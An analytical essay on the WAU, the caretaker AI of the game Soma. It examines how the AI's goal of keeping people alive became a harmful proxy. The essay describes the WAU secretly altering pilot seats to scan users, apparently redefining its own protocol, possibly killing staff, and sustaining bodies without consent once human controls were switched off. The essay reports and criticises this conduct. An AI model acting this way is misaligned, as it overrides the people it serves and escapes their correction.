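# The WAU in Soma: a fictional AI that keeps people alive at any cost

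## The game, the station and its caretaker machine

Soma is a survival horror game that the Swedish studio Frictional Games released on 22 September 2015 for Windows, macOS, Linux and the PlayStation 4. Thomas Grip directed it and Mikael Hedberg wrote it. The story takes place in 2104 in PATHOS-II, a research station on the floor of the North Atlantic, after a comet has destroyed all life on the surface. An AI, the WAU (short for Warden Unit), runs the station. Its job was maintenance before the comet, but since then it has been trying to keep humanity alive. It does this by sustaining bodies that should have died and running copies of people's minds inside machines, and the results are the source of most of the game's horror.

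The player sees through the eyes of Simon Jarrett, who has no weapons. There is "no fighting back", according to the publisher's blurb on PlayStation's *SOMA* page, so Simon hides from the creatures in the corridors, slips past them or runs. Between these encounters he solves puzzles, reads the emails, medical notes and terminal logs the crew left behind, and listens to their audio recordings. In 2017 Frictional added a "Safe Mode", in which the creatures still roam but cannot kill him.

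Metacritic, which averages critics' scores, has the PC version at 84 out of 100. Reviewers liked the story and the sound, but several found the monsters a tedious interruption to both. Frictional Games (2021) announced in March 2021 that the game had sold more than a million copies on PC, and a Nintendo Switch version followed in July 2025. The studio's next game, Ontos, takes up similar themes and is set in an abandoned hotel on the moon. In a trailer described by Miller (2026), in *Ontos Delivers Creepy Puzzles In New Gameplay Reveal*, someone has uploaded a human mind to a server made of live rats. Ontos was due in 2026, but Khan (2026), in *Highly Anticipated PS5 Sci-Fi Adventure Game Delayed*, reported a delay in July. It is now due "sometime in 2027" (Miller, 2026).

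### The station and the story

PATHOS-II began in the 2060s as a thermal mining operation. By the time of the comet, its main business was the Omega Space Gun, an electromagnetic launcher that sends small satellites into orbit. The station's sites are named after Greek letters. Most stand on an undersea plateau, while Tau, Phi and Alpha lie in the abyss below, a long ride down in a lift called the Climber. Alpha houses the core of the WAU. Carthage Industries, which built the WAU, kept Alpha secret from everyone on the station except three of its own employees.

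Catherine Chun, an engineer on the crew, designed the ARK, a satellite carrying a simulated world for copies of the crew's minds. She died in a scuffle over whether to launch it, and the Catherine whom Simon meets is a copy. Johan Ross, another crew member, was the AI specialist who steered and studied the WAU for Carthage. He died in December 2103 but now walks about in a body that the WAU repaired, and he wants the WAU destroyed.

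In May 2015 Simon, a bookshop worker with brain damage from a car crash, sits down for an experimental brain scan and wakes in Upsilon, a derelict power plant, in 2104, sixteen months after the comet struck. The man who sat for the scan died within weeks. The Simon who wakes is a copy of his mind, which the WAU has started up in the dead body of a crew member. He makes contact with Catherine, takes her for a living woman, and at Lambda finds her running in a broken robot. She wants to launch the ARK, which is at Tau. At Theta they try to take a submarine, but the copied mind already running in it panics, and the submarine tears loose from its dock and sinks. At Omicron Catherine therefore copies Simon into a second body, in a suit that can withstand the pressure, and the player decides whether to kill the Simon who remains in the chair. At Tau he finds the ARK and beside it Sarah Lindwall,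 the last living human, who asks him to switch off her life support. On the way to the launch site Ross guides him through Alpha and begs him to poison the WAU. The player chooses whether to do so, and a sea monster then kills Ross. On 11 May 2104, at Phi, Simon and Catherine copy themselves onto the ARK and fire the gun that launches it. Their copies wake in sunlight, but the Simon and Catherine who launched the ARK are still on the seabed, where Catherine's chip burns out during an argument and leaves Simon alone in the dark.

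### Scans, chips, seats, boxes and gel

Simon's story depends on the *scan*, a stored copy of a person's brain that a computer can run as a conscious mind. The person scanned stays in their own body and goes on with their life. Anyone who has the file can run it as often as they like, and each run is a separate mind that remembers the same past up to the moment of scanning.

In robots and reanimated corpses, a scan runs on a *cortex chip*. The critic Leonardo Andrade describes Simon as a digitized brain running on a chip "jammed into the spinal cord" of a headless body. The chip alone is not enough, as Catherine's case shows. Simon carries hers in an Omnitool, a handheld computer the crew used to open doors, which is too weak to run a mind by itself. According to the fan-written wiki on Fandom, she is conscious only while the Omnitool is docked to a terminal. She has no sense of the time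 between dockings.

Crew members sat in a *pilot seat* to steer working robots from a distance. Shortly after the comet hit, the WAU secretly altered the seats to scan whoever used them. Carl Semken, who handled robots at Upsilon, used one on 19 January 2103, a week after the impact, and felt unusually nauseous afterwards. Diagnostics found an electromagnetic spike around the helmet but no cause for it. The WAU later used scans like his to make what the crew named *mockingbirds*, robots that run a crew member's mind and are usually convinced they are still the human. The publisher writes on Steam that "the machines have started to think they are people", which is how the frightened crew sees it but the reverse of how the minds inside do.

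The *black box* is an implant that every staff member carries. It records what happens to them, so Simon can retrieve a dead person's last moments from the corpse. It also gives the WAU a way to affect the living. In the last days of December 2103, the WAU was using a lot of electromagnetic energy to repair Ross's body, and staff at Omicron had headaches and bled from the nose and eyes. On 16 January 2104, the boxes overloaded and killed them.

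*Structure gel* is a black liquid with graphene in a petroleum base. It conducts electricity, carries signals and accepts instructions, and a technician can "calibrate" it for a particular job. According to Fandom's *Structure Gel* article, it can reboot dead machines, repair structural and electrical damage, mutate living tissue and bring dead tissue back to a sort of sleepwalk. Small doses are harmless to people, but large ones cause nausea and possibly coma. All the gel in PATHOS-II was linked to the WAU, which could act wherever the gel was present.

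The staff at Omicron ran experiments on the gel. In March 2103, Lisa Cameron found that it kept working for a while after she cut the power, and that it made simple machinery run better. In anything complicated, the extra information the WAU had put into the gel made it behave like a cancer and eventually ruined the host. In May, her colleague Jacob Halperin applied gel to a dead mouse and put it in with a live one. The dead mouse got up, sat apathetically for a quarter of an hour, killed the live mouse, and stopped moving half an hour later because the gel inside it had set solid. In July, he tried again with gel from which the staff had removed the WAU's instructions, and used electromagnets to keep a weak current flowing through the body. This mouse did not harden but wandered as if asleep, and he could steer it to some degree. That December, Paula Lansky concluded that the gel had acquired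 no new properties and that the problem was the machine controlling it.

People also got used to the gel. *Item #3098 "Amalgam"*, an in-fiction report on the game's promotional website, describes a leak at Upsilon in which gel dripped onto a control board and fused with it. The production line kept running, and Upsilon's chief, Jane Adams, decided to leave the board alone for as long as it worked.

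### What anyone can tell about the WAU

Three terms from AI research are useful for thinking about a machine like this. *Alignment* is the problem of making an AI pursue what people want, as opposed to something that merely resembles it. AI's *objective* is the thing it is in fact trying to bring about, whatever its designers wrote down or hoped for. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what people care about, as a pulse is for a life worth living, and the two can come apart when a system pursues the stand-in hard. (The game also has a monster called a Proxy, which is unrelated.)

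Players have to infer the WAU's objective, because it never speaks to Simon. Ross mentions in his logs a protocol that it follows, but he does not quote it. The only account of the WAU speaking comes from an unreliable witness, Terry Akers, who was alone at Delta and swallowing large amounts of gel. He heard it tell him that he did not need his eyes to see, and he gouged them out. The Fandom article classes this as a psychotic episode. Since nothing else in the article suggests that the WAU talks to people, it seems safest to treat the voice as Akers's own.

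The remaining evidence is documents and the WAU's actions. Players began sorting the documents at once. In *Timeline of events in SOMA*, the Reddit user elaine_benes (2015) arranged the logs, emails and terminal entries by date, with help from other members of the game's forum, and last revised the result on 2 October 2015, ten days after the game's release. The timeline runs from Simon's birth to the launch of the ARK. It has question marks where the game gives no date and marks guesses with words like "presumably", which makes it more trustworthy than most fan histories.

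It still contains errors from its source material. The doctor who scans Simon gives his birthday as 16 July 1988, but the station's file on him has 31 July 1989. One of the Climber's logs has different dates in its title and its text. Transcribers have also made mistakes. The letter in which Carthage congratulated its people on making the WAU "a station-wide presence" is dated 7 April 2102 in the timeline and 7 March on the wiki. In the wiki's article, the WAU starts up Simon on 9 May 2104 in the body text but on 9 March in a footnote. May must be right, since Simon restores power, crosses the station and launches the ARK by 11 May. Anyone quoting a date from a single entry should expect similar errors.

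Some of the documents are lies, which is a worse problem than the dates. Julia Dahl, one of the three Carthage employees, wrote two accounts of a failed attempt to evacuate Tau in September 2103. In her official report, she said that she heard the evacuees die over the radio and that she then fled. In her private account, she hoped that Ross had got back safely, and she admitted that she had reported a complete failure so that nobody would try again and disturb his work on the WAU. People on the plateau believed the official report and gave up on everyone at Tau, where several people were still alive and running out of food. A player who finds only that report will believe it too.

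The wiki also draws freely on *Transmissions*, a live-action web series that Frictional released around the game. This is a problem because the series is a prequel of sorts and does not strictly belong to the game's own history. The series and the game sometimes agree. According to the wiki's summary of the series, Imogen Reed, whose body Simon later inhabits, shut down Upsilon's generator in December 2103. In the game, when Simon turns the power back on, the plant's computer gives the downtime as 143 days, and counting back from 9 May gives 18 December. That agreement is some reason to trust what the series shows about Reed, but not what it shows about the WAU's motives.

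Ross is the main witness to the WAU's motives. He ran the machine, at first with admiration, and claims in his logs that it is trying to help. He also had a secret to keep, and by the end he was planning to kill it, but the WAU's actions support his claim. Across the station, Simon finds people it has fitted with crude life support and minds it has worked to start up. Its growths on the walls can also heal him, and Gamepressure's *Omicron station* directs wounded players to one in the dining hall. If the WAU wanted people dead, it had easier options. Its actions don't always make its motives clear, though. The overload that killed Omicron's staff might have been an attack, because one of them was about to carry poison to Alpha, or a side effect of the effort to revive Ross. The wiki rightly leaves the question open.

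Sources disagree about what kind of thing the WAU is. General accounts of the game often call it an artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can work on any sort of problem. The wiki's article says it bears no malice because it has no ability to "think" at all, but later describes it as "enraged" by Ross and ordering a sea monster to kill him. For most purposes the dispute doesn't matter, because a system can have an objective in the sense given above without any inner life. It only has to steer events reliably towards some result, and the WAU plainly does that. The dispute does matter when judging whether the WAU could have understood that its results were bad. Even Claudia Eames, who managed Omicron and had laboratories and live specimens to work with, wrote in December 2103 that she could not say for sure whether she was looking at "bad code or a carefully programmed mercy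 killing".

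## How a maintenance system came to preserve humanity

### From Carthage's letter to the spread of the gel

Carthage Industries built the WAU to oversee operations at every PATHOS-II site, which in practice meant managing air, temperature and power. In the spring of 2102, the company's supervisory board wrote to congratulate Mark Sarang, officially an intelligence analyst at Theta, on extending the WAU across the whole station. The account of this letter in *Timeline of events in SOMA* is mostly about Johan Ross, whom the board wanted to "steer and study" the WAU from Alpha without interference. The board told Sarang to contact Julia Dahl at Omicron if he ever needed to "forcefully eliminate any opposition".

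The WAU now reached every site, but people still had their own controls. In an undated audio log, Ross says he has persuaded Heather Wolchezk, the site service engineer, to turn off all external control systems, "making the WAU our de facto caretaker". He adds that it is exceeding expectations so far. *Timeline of events in SOMA* places this log before the comet.

"The Coin Flip", one of the *SOMA Short Stories* Frictional published on the game's website, shows such a handover from the point of view of someone who lost out. Baxter Rogers used to decide how to channel heat through the Upsilon power plant, providing human oversight of its computers. Wolchezk gives that job to the WAU and leaves Rogers with maintenance. The story treats the change as recent and is set around the time of Rogers's brain scan in August 2103, seven months after the impact. Either the story's dates are imprecise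 or Wolchezk gave up control in stages, and the power plant came late in the process.

The comet struck at 05:13 on 12 January 2103. Upsilon had last heard from New York on the 10th, from London on the 11th, and from the main office in Lisbon twenty-one minutes before the impact. After that, the crew had no superiors to consult. A few days later, Ross noted that the WAU had dropped to a low-energy state. It still ran climate and life support but was "simplifying the pattern—redefining its protocol". He doesn't explain either phrase, and nobody else on the station seems to have noticed the change as it happened.

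Its effects came quickly. Within a week, the pilot seat at Upsilon scanned Carl Semken. On 9 March, an unknown user asked Omicron's computer for temporary access, using a command that contained the letters "WAU". Two weeks later, Lisa Cameron was writing her first reports of gel behaving strangely. In another undated entry, Ross describes gel "bursting through pipes and bleeding through walls" all around the station. He could not see what the WAU would gain from this but assumed it was intentional. He later took the size of the growth in the core chamber as proof of "heightened awareness", but size is weak evidence of awareness, since mould can also fill a room.

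The growth started from a small core, which Fandom describes as a sphere of white organic matter hanging from four prongs. Three large needles stood around it, through which someone at a workstation could inject changes to its biological code. According to the wiki, "presumably" after an injection of structure gel, the sphere opened a fleshy mouth, began to look rotten and distributed gel so fast that the build-up inside it broke its mounting and dropped it on the floor. If the guess about the injection is right, a person set off the growth, though the wiki gives no name or date.

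Kotaku's *Some players are rooting for the bad guy as humanity’s last hope* gives a different order of events, in which the WAU starts doing whatever it can to preserve people only after it notices crew members killing themselves following Catherine's scans for the ARK. The dates rule this out. Sarang's suicide, the first of that series, was on 12 July 2103, almost six months after Semken's session in the seat. By then Cameron had been reporting on the altered gel since March.

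### What the protocol asked for

None of the station documents quoted in the timeline or on the wiki gives the wording of the WAU's protocol. The closest is a log headed "Termination", in which Ross writes that the machine is trying to "save its creators from all this, just like the protocol demands". The phrase "preserve humanity" is inferred from that remark and from the WAU's later actions.

Many writers present the reconstruction as fact. According to the Fandom wiki, the WAU's "primary protocol became preserving Humanity", and Critical Video Game Studies' *horror as the machine* states that the WAU "was programmed to preserve humanity". Players have other versions. When Omertoso (2015), in *[SPOILERS] Johan Ross*, asked what had happened at Alpha, a player called centuryon replied that the WAU's task was to preserve the lives of its charges in the station, which before the comet mainly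 meant regulating the atmosphere and other environmental controls.

An order to save the WAU's creators would cover the crew, or on a strict reading only Carthage's engineers, but not Simon, a bookshop worker who died in 2015. Under an order to preserve humanity as a species, the WAU could let most of the crew die as long as enough survived to have children. An order to preserve life in general might extend to the fish, which the WAU did alter, though nobody knows why. Its conduct better fits something like "keep every human body and mind running", because it starts up Simon and preserves individuals who are no use to the species, but this is also an inference from its behaviour.

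The WAU may have left one piece of its own writing. A string of capitalised words scrolls past on the pilot seat where Simon wakes, beginning "RESTORE LIFE SIMON" and later including SOUL, DEAD, REED and SAVE. 1minus1is0 (2015), in *[MASSIVE PLOT SPOILER DISCUSSION]* translated it as a program in which LIFE is a true-or-false test and RESTORE is an operation that the machine repeats until the test comes out true. From this and the station's logs, he concluded that the WAU understands its directive and loves humans more than a dog loves its master. Another player, Kein, replied that this read like fan fiction, which seems a fair criticism of the claim about love. The string does suggest that the WAU was trying to restore somebody, but apart from an unexplained "OK", it doesn't specify what would count as success.

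It is also unclear whether the goal changed at all. "Termination" is undated, so "the protocol" could be the one Carthage wrote or the one the WAU had redefined. If Carthage's version already required the machine to save people, the comet changed only the methods needed. If the WAU added that requirement itself, Carthage had built a machine that could edit its own instructions, which is more alarming. Thomas Grip, the game's director, leans towards the first reading. He told Kotaku that a directive can work fine in one situation and then "get a bit weird" if the rest of the world dies, "even if it's just following stuff". His comment is good evidence of the studio's intent, but a player has only Ross's two remarks to go on.

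### How a harmless task went wrong

If Grip is right, the fault was there from the start, but nobody could have seen it before the comet. The WAU kept people alive by keeping the station warm, powered and full of breathable air. The crew managed the rest of their lives themselves, with food and letters from the surface and a way home at the end of a contract. Under those conditions, a machine that tracked only whether people had a pulse would have behaved just like one that tracked whether they were living well, so Ross had no way of telling which kind the WAU was.

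After the comet struck, food stopped coming and nobody could leave. Over the following year, people died of injuries, hunger and suicide. If the WAU's task was still to keep people alive, ordinary means such as air conditioning were no longer enough. It also had access to the gel, the pilot seats and the cortex chips, which it had little reason to use on people while the ordinary means worked.

To rule these methods out, the WAU would have needed some standard for what a human life has to include. In "Termination", Ross asks, "But really, what is good enough?" He wonders what counts as human, and whether "walking corpses" or a group of machines that think they are human would be acceptable. He doesn't answer these questions, but concludes that people can't trust a machine to understand such things and that the project has to end.

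In another of the short stories, "Good Bye Mr Munshi", the scientist who scanned Simon faces the same question. David Munshi, now in his seventies and newly retired, tells a journalist that a scan running in a machine would be a new entity that merely thought it was Simon. The journalist asks whether there is such a thing as "good enough" in being human. Munshi wants to argue that nobody can be a little bit human, any more than a little bit pregnant, but he is at a loss. The journalist also asks what it would mean if the copy said it was happy and other people accepted it. After the journalist leaves, Munshi writes down a title, "Good Enough - The Limits of Being Human", and then throws the page away.

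So the WAU lacked a definition that one of the founders of its world's brain-scanning technology couldn't write. The essayist at AmbiGaming Corner emphasises this, noting that the humans on the station couldn't work out what saving humanity would look like either. That doesn't fully excuse the design, because nobody needs a complete theory of human life to exclude the worst outcomes. A crude rule such as "ask the person, and stop if they say no" would have covered Sarah Lindwall, who is awake and wants to die. It wouldn't have helped with the unconscious, who can't be asked, but there is no sign that anyone at Carthage tried even that.

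The WAU's incomplete instruction was more dangerous because, by 2103, hardly anyone could correct it. The external controls were off, and the needles at Alpha, the only means of altering the WAU directly, were in a laboratory that only three people knew about. According to centuryon, even Ross could only monitor the machine once it had begun to grow. This is again a player's interpretation, but it fits Ross's logs, in which he watches the gel spread and, like everyone else, guesses at why.

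### Counting lives and valuing them

Four days before the game came out, Frictional explained its interest in such failures in a PlayStation Blog post, *The complex philosophical conundrums fueling PS4 sci-fi horror SOMA* (2015). Its example is a self-driving car that can save four people in the car ahead only by driving off a bridge with its own passenger. Rules that sound reasonable could still lead the car to kill people. If its programmers tell it to save as many lives as possible, it may kill its passenger, and if they tell it to protect the passenger at all costs, it may plough through pedestrians.

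The WAU can also change how many people there are to count. The example below uses invented numbers to show what follows from that. Ten crew members remain, but the supplies will properly support only two. Each life is scored by how well it goes, with 1 for an excellent life, 0 for a life without any experience, good or bad, and a negative number for a life that is worse than nothing for the person living it.

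| Option | Number of living humans | Sum of how well their lives go |
|---|---|---|
| A: two people live well, at 0.8 each | 2 | 1.6 |
| B: ten people stay alive but unconscious, at 0 each | 10 | 0 |
| C: the ten of option B, plus forty distressed copies at −0.5 each | 50 | −20 |

A machine that maximises the count ranks C first and A last, and one that maximises the sum ranks them the other way round. Neither ranking comes from an arithmetic mistake, and the choice of C doesn't come from a wish to hurt anybody.

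The example assumes that lives can be scored. Many people would deny that a single scale could cover a working engineer, a body in a coma and a frightened mind inside a robot, or that one person's contentment can cancel out another's suffering. The sum also counts only the loss of life for the eight people who die in option A, and leaves out anything they were owed.

Other assumptions are easier to vary. The count puts C ahead only if copies are human, which is one of the things Ross was asking. If they aren't, the three options come to 2, 10 and 10, and making copies adds nothing to the count. The sum puts A ahead of B only if the unconscious people have little hope of recovering. If each of them has a better than one in five chance of waking up to a life at 0.8, the expected value of B is more than 1.6 and B overtakes A. Players who defend the WAU want to make roughly this bet. Grip paraphrases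 them to Kotaku as saying that Simon "turned out pretty good" and that the machine only needs time.

Giving the WAU the sum as its objective would not have been safe either. If the forty copies were only just better off than nothing, at 0.05 each, option C would total 2 and beat two people living well. It would also matter how the WAU raised the score. Grip imagines it settling for people who are "breathing and thinking", then discovering that it has to provide happiness too and concluding, "Just inject the right drugs into them". Most people can see that a count of living bodies is a poor proxy. A happiness score would have looked much better, and Ross might have taken longer to become alarmed.

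### How much of it was the crew's own doing

In "The Coin Flip", the dispatcher Peter Strasky reminds Catherine that she once compared blaming the WAU to "blaming evolution for killer sharks". She replies that the WAU's name is only shorthand for all the madness it has spawned. Strasky is uneasy about that because he has heard colleagues talk as if the WAU were a god out to kill them all. Catherine's comparison is more useful than treating the WAU as a god, but the WAU, unlike evolution, had designers and supervisors.

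Carthage's secrecy kept the problem away from the people best able to study it. The scientists at Omicron took until December 2103 to conclude that the WAU was causing the trouble with the gel. Ross knew far more, but he was in the abyss, and he wrote in "Termination" that he would need Omicron's help to shut the project down. Raleigh Herber, the Omicron dispatcher who eventually tried to act on his plan, did not learn that Alpha existed until around the turn of the year.

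Dahl made the separation worse with her false report of September 2103. She meant it to protect Ross's research, but his log of the same day shows that he wanted to stop. He had welcomed the evacuation as "an excuse to leave Alpha and abandon the WAU", but creatures that the WAU had altered drove his party back. Dahl's story about savage wildlife also scared two colleagues out of maintaining the communication probes. She admitted in her private notes that the restrictions were "slightly more severe" than she had expected, but she accepted them as long as Ross was left alone.

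Ross didn't get another chance to leave until 26 December, when he set out to warn Dahl and Sarang that the WAU was out of control. By then Sarang had been dead for five months. Ross died on the way, and the lift delivered his body to Omicron.

Dahl's lie can't explain why the WAU changed, because the WAU had been redefining its protocol since January. But because of the lie, Ross lost more than three months in which he might have told somebody. Dahl lied because the board wanted Ross left undisturbed, even though the board had presumably burned with the rest of the surface eight months earlier.

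Dahl may have come to regret it. In January 2104 she knew Herber was looking for Alpha, and she recorded that she could not bring herself to stop Herber. MGMons (2016), in *[SPOILERS] What was the meaning of "Delenda Est"?* noticed that Dahl signs off her audio logs with "Delenda Est", from the Latin for "Carthage must be destroyed". A player who replied thought she very likely meant the WAU, but she could as easily have meant her employer.

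Turning off the external controls looks like the most serious of these failures, since secrecy and lies would have mattered less if the crew could have safely switched the WAU off. The decision was understandable, because the WAU was doing better than expected and separate controls must have seemed redundant. But Ross and Wolchezk could learn very little from its good performance in ordinary conditions about what it would do in extraordinary ones.

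How much they gave up is uncertain. 1minus1is0 claims that Ross and his colleagues removed "all safety constraints", which goes well beyond what the log shows. The external systems may have been only independent thermostats and pumps. The only failsafe in the timeline is one that Carthage added in 2098 to the black boxes, which were implants in the crew. Still, people would need independent pumps to keep breathing if they shut down the WAU.

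According to Fandom's summary of the series *Transmissions*, Imogen Reed shuts down Upsilon's generator to kill the WAU. This also stops the ventilation, and she suffocates, while the WAU keeps going for a time on power from Alpha. The series doesn't establish how the station in the game was wired.

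## Bodies kept alive: Amy Azzaro, the crew of Theta and Sarah Lindwall

### Two mice and a dead man

Jacob Halperin's tests on two dead mice are the simplest case of the gel's effect on flesh, because they raised no question about what the subject wanted. The mouse he treated with the WAU's gel in May 2103 turned violent, while the one he treated with cleaned gel in July stayed calm. The July test followed up a suggestion by Lisa Cameron, who had written in March that the staff could use the gel if they first removed the WAU's "bad code". Claudia Eames produced the clean batch, and Halperin called the results "impressive" in a log quoted in *Timeline of events in SOMA*.

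He changed both the gel and the current he ran through the body, so his notes can't show why the second mouse was calmer. He also tried each method on only one animal. Neither trial brought back much of the mouse, and although he was pleased with the second animal, he thought it looked catatonic.

The WAU restored far more of Johan Ross. Fandom describes him as "half-dead" when the staff at Omicron took him off the Climber in the last days of 2103, but Julia Dahl reported that he was dead, and Cameron, who studied the body, called it a corpse. The staff kept it in a glass tube inside a containment cell. On 15 January Cameron wrote that the WAU was "definitely repairing" it. The WAU was consuming the tube, and radiation seemed to be directing the gel already in the body. Dahl wrote that she wouldn't be surprised if it "just got up and left". Cameron expected the ringing in everyone's heads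 to stop once Ross reached "100%", which she thought would take hours, but the overload killed the staff first.

When Simon meets Ross in May, Ross remembers his work and still argues for his plan. The WAU could therefore restore a person in at least one case, and that person wants to destroy it. In the forum thread that 1minus1is0 started, a player called humanoid asked why the machine would go to such trouble for an enemy. 1minus1is0 answered that the WAU's directive was to preserve humans and that Ross was a human, "although a corpse". Humanoid wondered whether Ross mattered more to it than other people because he had worked in direct contact with it for so long.

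At Tau, the WAU also reanimated Nicolai Ivashkin, one of the engineers who had brought the ARK down, and Vic Auclair, who had ordered the station's failed evacuation. Both lie comatose in their beds, according to Fandom. Ross may have been easier to revive. He had probably been dead for only a day or two when he reached Omicron, he already had gel in him, and the WAU spent more than two weeks and a great deal of energy on him.

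### Amy Azzaro

Amy Azzaro was a field service technician at Upsilon. When most of the crew left for Theta at the end of April 2103, she and Carl Semken stayed behind to automate the power plant, and on 4 May they were about to follow. In her next call, which is undated, she said that "everything went to hell", that Semken was dead and that she was heading for the backup shuttle alone. According to TV Tropes, she had just watched a robot kill him and had fought back with an electric shock. The timeline's compiler thinks she was badly hurt or died while trying to power the shuttle.

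Simon finds her about a year later in a maintenance room beside the shuttle track. A stalk of the WAU's growth has fused with her body and breathes for her. She is awake and can talk to him. The growth runs on electricity from a box next to her, and Simon needs that electricity to take the shuttle to Lambda.

Two cables run from the box. Gamepressure tells players to detach both, but the SOMA Wiki walkthrough says they can pull either one, and that pulling the second is optional and doesn't affect the journey. The wiki is probably right, because a player who always pulls both would never find out that one is enough. The wiki also lists another chance to talk to Amy after the first cable is pulled, so she evidently doesn't die at once.

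Simon has to pull the first cable to get where he is going, whatever Amy thinks. He gains nothing from pulling the second, so the only good reason to do it would be for her sake, and for that he would need to know what she wants.

Amy's best-known line is "Nothing is allowed to die." The essay *Why SOMA Matters* uses it to explain that the station is hell because life support there has taken away the possibility of death. Players who defend the WAU also use the line, as a fair statement of the machine's purpose. It is unclear whether Amy is asking to die or telling a stranger how things work on the station. On AmbiGaming Corner, an essayist writing as Athena notes that Simon brushes off killing her as necessary or even merciful, though Amy "might have disagreed with him".

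### The sleepers at Theta

Terry Akers ran Delta until August 2103, when Theta's administrator decided to move Delta's crew to Theta and told Akers he would not be in charge there. He refused to go, and during the months alone he began swallowing gel. Peter Strasky, Theta's dispatcher, kept offering to fetch him, most recently on Christmas Day, and on 15 January 2104 Akers accepted. He attacked the divers Strasky sent, injected them with gel and took their zeppelin, a transport craft. Before leaving, he sent the WAU a message saying he wanted to "tuck in" the people at Theta so he could "watch them sleep".

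Emma Alvaro, one of Theta's staff, brought Akers in unconscious early the next morning. Dr Nadine Masters broke off while typing a report on him that warned about mutations from all the gel he had eaten. Months later, her body is still breathing at the desk, joined to the WAU's growth. Akers and several Proxies, humans altered by the gel, overran the station and put many of the survivors into comas inside growths that Fandom calls "mind coral".

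1minus1is0 says there was no massacre at Theta and that everyone is alive and connected, apart from the suicides and the people who fled. The timeline doesn't support this. Jane Adams and Aashish Shankar had apparently died before Brandon Wan tried to draw Akers away from the others, and two of the divers had died at Delta. Five people got out of Theta, but none reached safety. The station's list for 1 January has 21 living residents, so without those nine, at most twelve can be asleep there.

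It is also unclear how much of this the WAU caused. 1minus1is0 thinks that Akers, who had turned the WAU into a religion, acted on his own, and that the WAU then took over the bodies because connecting people served its goal, whatever his reasons. This seems the most likely account, since the voice in Akers's head was probably his own. Even if the WAU didn't plan the attack, it is responsible for what has happened to the survivors since.

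The player sees such a sleep from the inside only through Simon. When a Proxy catches him at Theta, he finds himself back in his old life with Ashley Hall, the friend who died in the crash that damaged his brain. Humanoid took this as a glimpse of what the crew experience and thought it might be better than the ARK, since it draws on a person's own past and idea of happiness. 1minus1is0 had imagined something more like limbo.

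In *SOMA EP16*, Shamus (2016) asked readers of his blog what they had done about the WAU. One of them, Quent, recalled that Simon can hear some of the bodies murmuring happily as he escapes. Quent compared their situation to the experience machine, a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick about a device that would give people any experiences they liked while their bodies floated in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they were doing them. Quent was less sure, and thought something might be lost but such a life could still be worth living. Another reader, Narkis, had no doubt that the people the WAU was keeping alive were suffering.

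The dream is decent evidence that the WAU can make someone feel happy. It is weaker evidence about the crew, because their minds are in living brains, while Simon's runs on a chip that the WAU set up itself. But the WAU had done something similar to a living person in June 2103, when a machine it had corrupted surrounded the engineer Imogen Reed with an artificial reality and scanned her, so the crew at Theta may plausibly be having pleasant dreams too. Simon's dream is short, and nobody knows whether the crew's dreams go on all the time, whether everyone has them or whether they stay pleasant after four months. The murmuring may not be a sign of contentment, because sleepers make all sorts of noises and a player who has just seen Simon's pleasant dream is primed to hear them as happy.

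### Sarah Lindwall

Sarah Lindwall was a payload technician at Theta who went down to the abyss with the ARK team at Christmas 2103. The others at Tau died of illness, injury or hunger, or left and didn't come back. When Simon arrives in May, she is in a chair in the infirmary, attached to a life support machine and guarding the ARK, which she lets him take. According to the encyclopaedia article *Soma (video game)*, she has now handed over her job and learned that she is probably the last human alive, and she asks him to turn the machine off. He can do it or leave her.

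Sarah is almost certainly being kept alive by ordinary medical equipment that she or her colleagues set up. The timeline, compiled from the game's own logs, describes her as "hooked up to life support", while its entry for Amy names the WAU. Fandom's article on Tau describes an ordinary life support machine, and Gamepressure describes the player disconnecting her from "life support systems". None of them mentions a growth. Sarah also had good reason to keep the gel away from her chair, because she was guarding something that Catherine wanted to keep out of the WAU's reach. Athena believes that the WAU is keeping Sarah alive, which is an easy mistake to make because gel covers much of Tau and the WAU has revived two dead men there.

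The WAU wasn't running Sarah's machine, so asking people's permission before sustaining them would have made no difference to her. It is responsible for her situation in another way, because the animals it altered kept people from leaving Tau. Her case also shows that human medicine can leave someone alive in a state she no longer wants, even when it works as intended.

Writers on the game have compared these scenes to end-of-life care. RF Generation's *When a Game Asks Big Questions* discusses euthanasia alongside the question of when a life ends. Luka Perušić develops the comparison further in *Euthanasia in Video Games* (2022), a survey of mercy killing in games. He explains that euthanasia usually presupposes that death ends something that has permanently overcome a person's will to live or made their life irreparably meaningless, and that the person who dies must find that death good.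 He adds that it matters greatly whether someone ends a patient's life because of terminal illness, unbearable pain, or unbearable pain together with the patient's request. The Dutch law of 2002 requires both a request and unbearable suffering with no hope of relief.

Sarah plainly meets the condition about the request. Her suffering is harder to classify. She is very weak, but according to Fandom she asks to die because she doesn't want to live on in solitude, and a doctor might hesitate to treat loneliness as a terminal condition. In ordinary life a doctor could look for company for her, or hope that she would feel differently in a month. Neither is possible at Tau. Simon's act is also less controversial than most euthanasia because he switches off life support. Many legal systems let a competent adult refuse life support, and treat switching it off at the patient's request differently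 from giving a lethal drug. On that view Simon is withdrawing treatment, and he would have to justify refusing her rather than agreeing.

Perušić's description does not fit Amy's case from the start, because Simon pulls the first cable to power a shuttle. He would have done it whether or not she was glad of it.

### Being alive and having a life

Sarah isn't strictly the last living human if Masters is still breathing at her desk and up to a dozen people are asleep at Theta, though almost everyone who writes about Sarah calls her that. Most players don't count the people the WAU keeps alive with gel, and Shamus presumably hadn't either when he remarked that players had just seen the last human die. When a reader called DGM asked about them, Shamus joked that somebody might already have unplugged them.

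Athena distinguishes "being alive" from "having a life". Her first job was caring for people with profound disabilities, many of whom had survived infancy only through extraordinary medical measures. Some were in constant pain, and as far as anyone could tell they were aware of little beyond the sensation of the moment. She and her colleagues used to ask one another when living becomes merely existing. Her complaint is that the WAU never considers this question and treats existence as enough.

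The game offers several candidates for what the WAU leaves out. The table shows how the three cases fare on four of them.

| | Awareness | Agency | Consent | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy Azzaro | Awake | Can talk, can't move | Unknown | No visible improvement in a year |
| The sleepers at Theta | Perhaps of a dream | None outside the dream | Never given | Depend on the WAU |
| Sarah Lindwall | Awake | Can decide, can't leave | Withdrawn | None |

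Awareness explains why players forget the sleepers, but it is a poor test of whether to keep someone alive. Amy and Sarah pass it, yet they seem the worst off, while the people who fail it may be happy in the company of their dead friends. Using awareness to condemn the WAU would also imply that some of Athena's former clients had no lives at all. Athena doesn't say that, and she speaks of them with affection.

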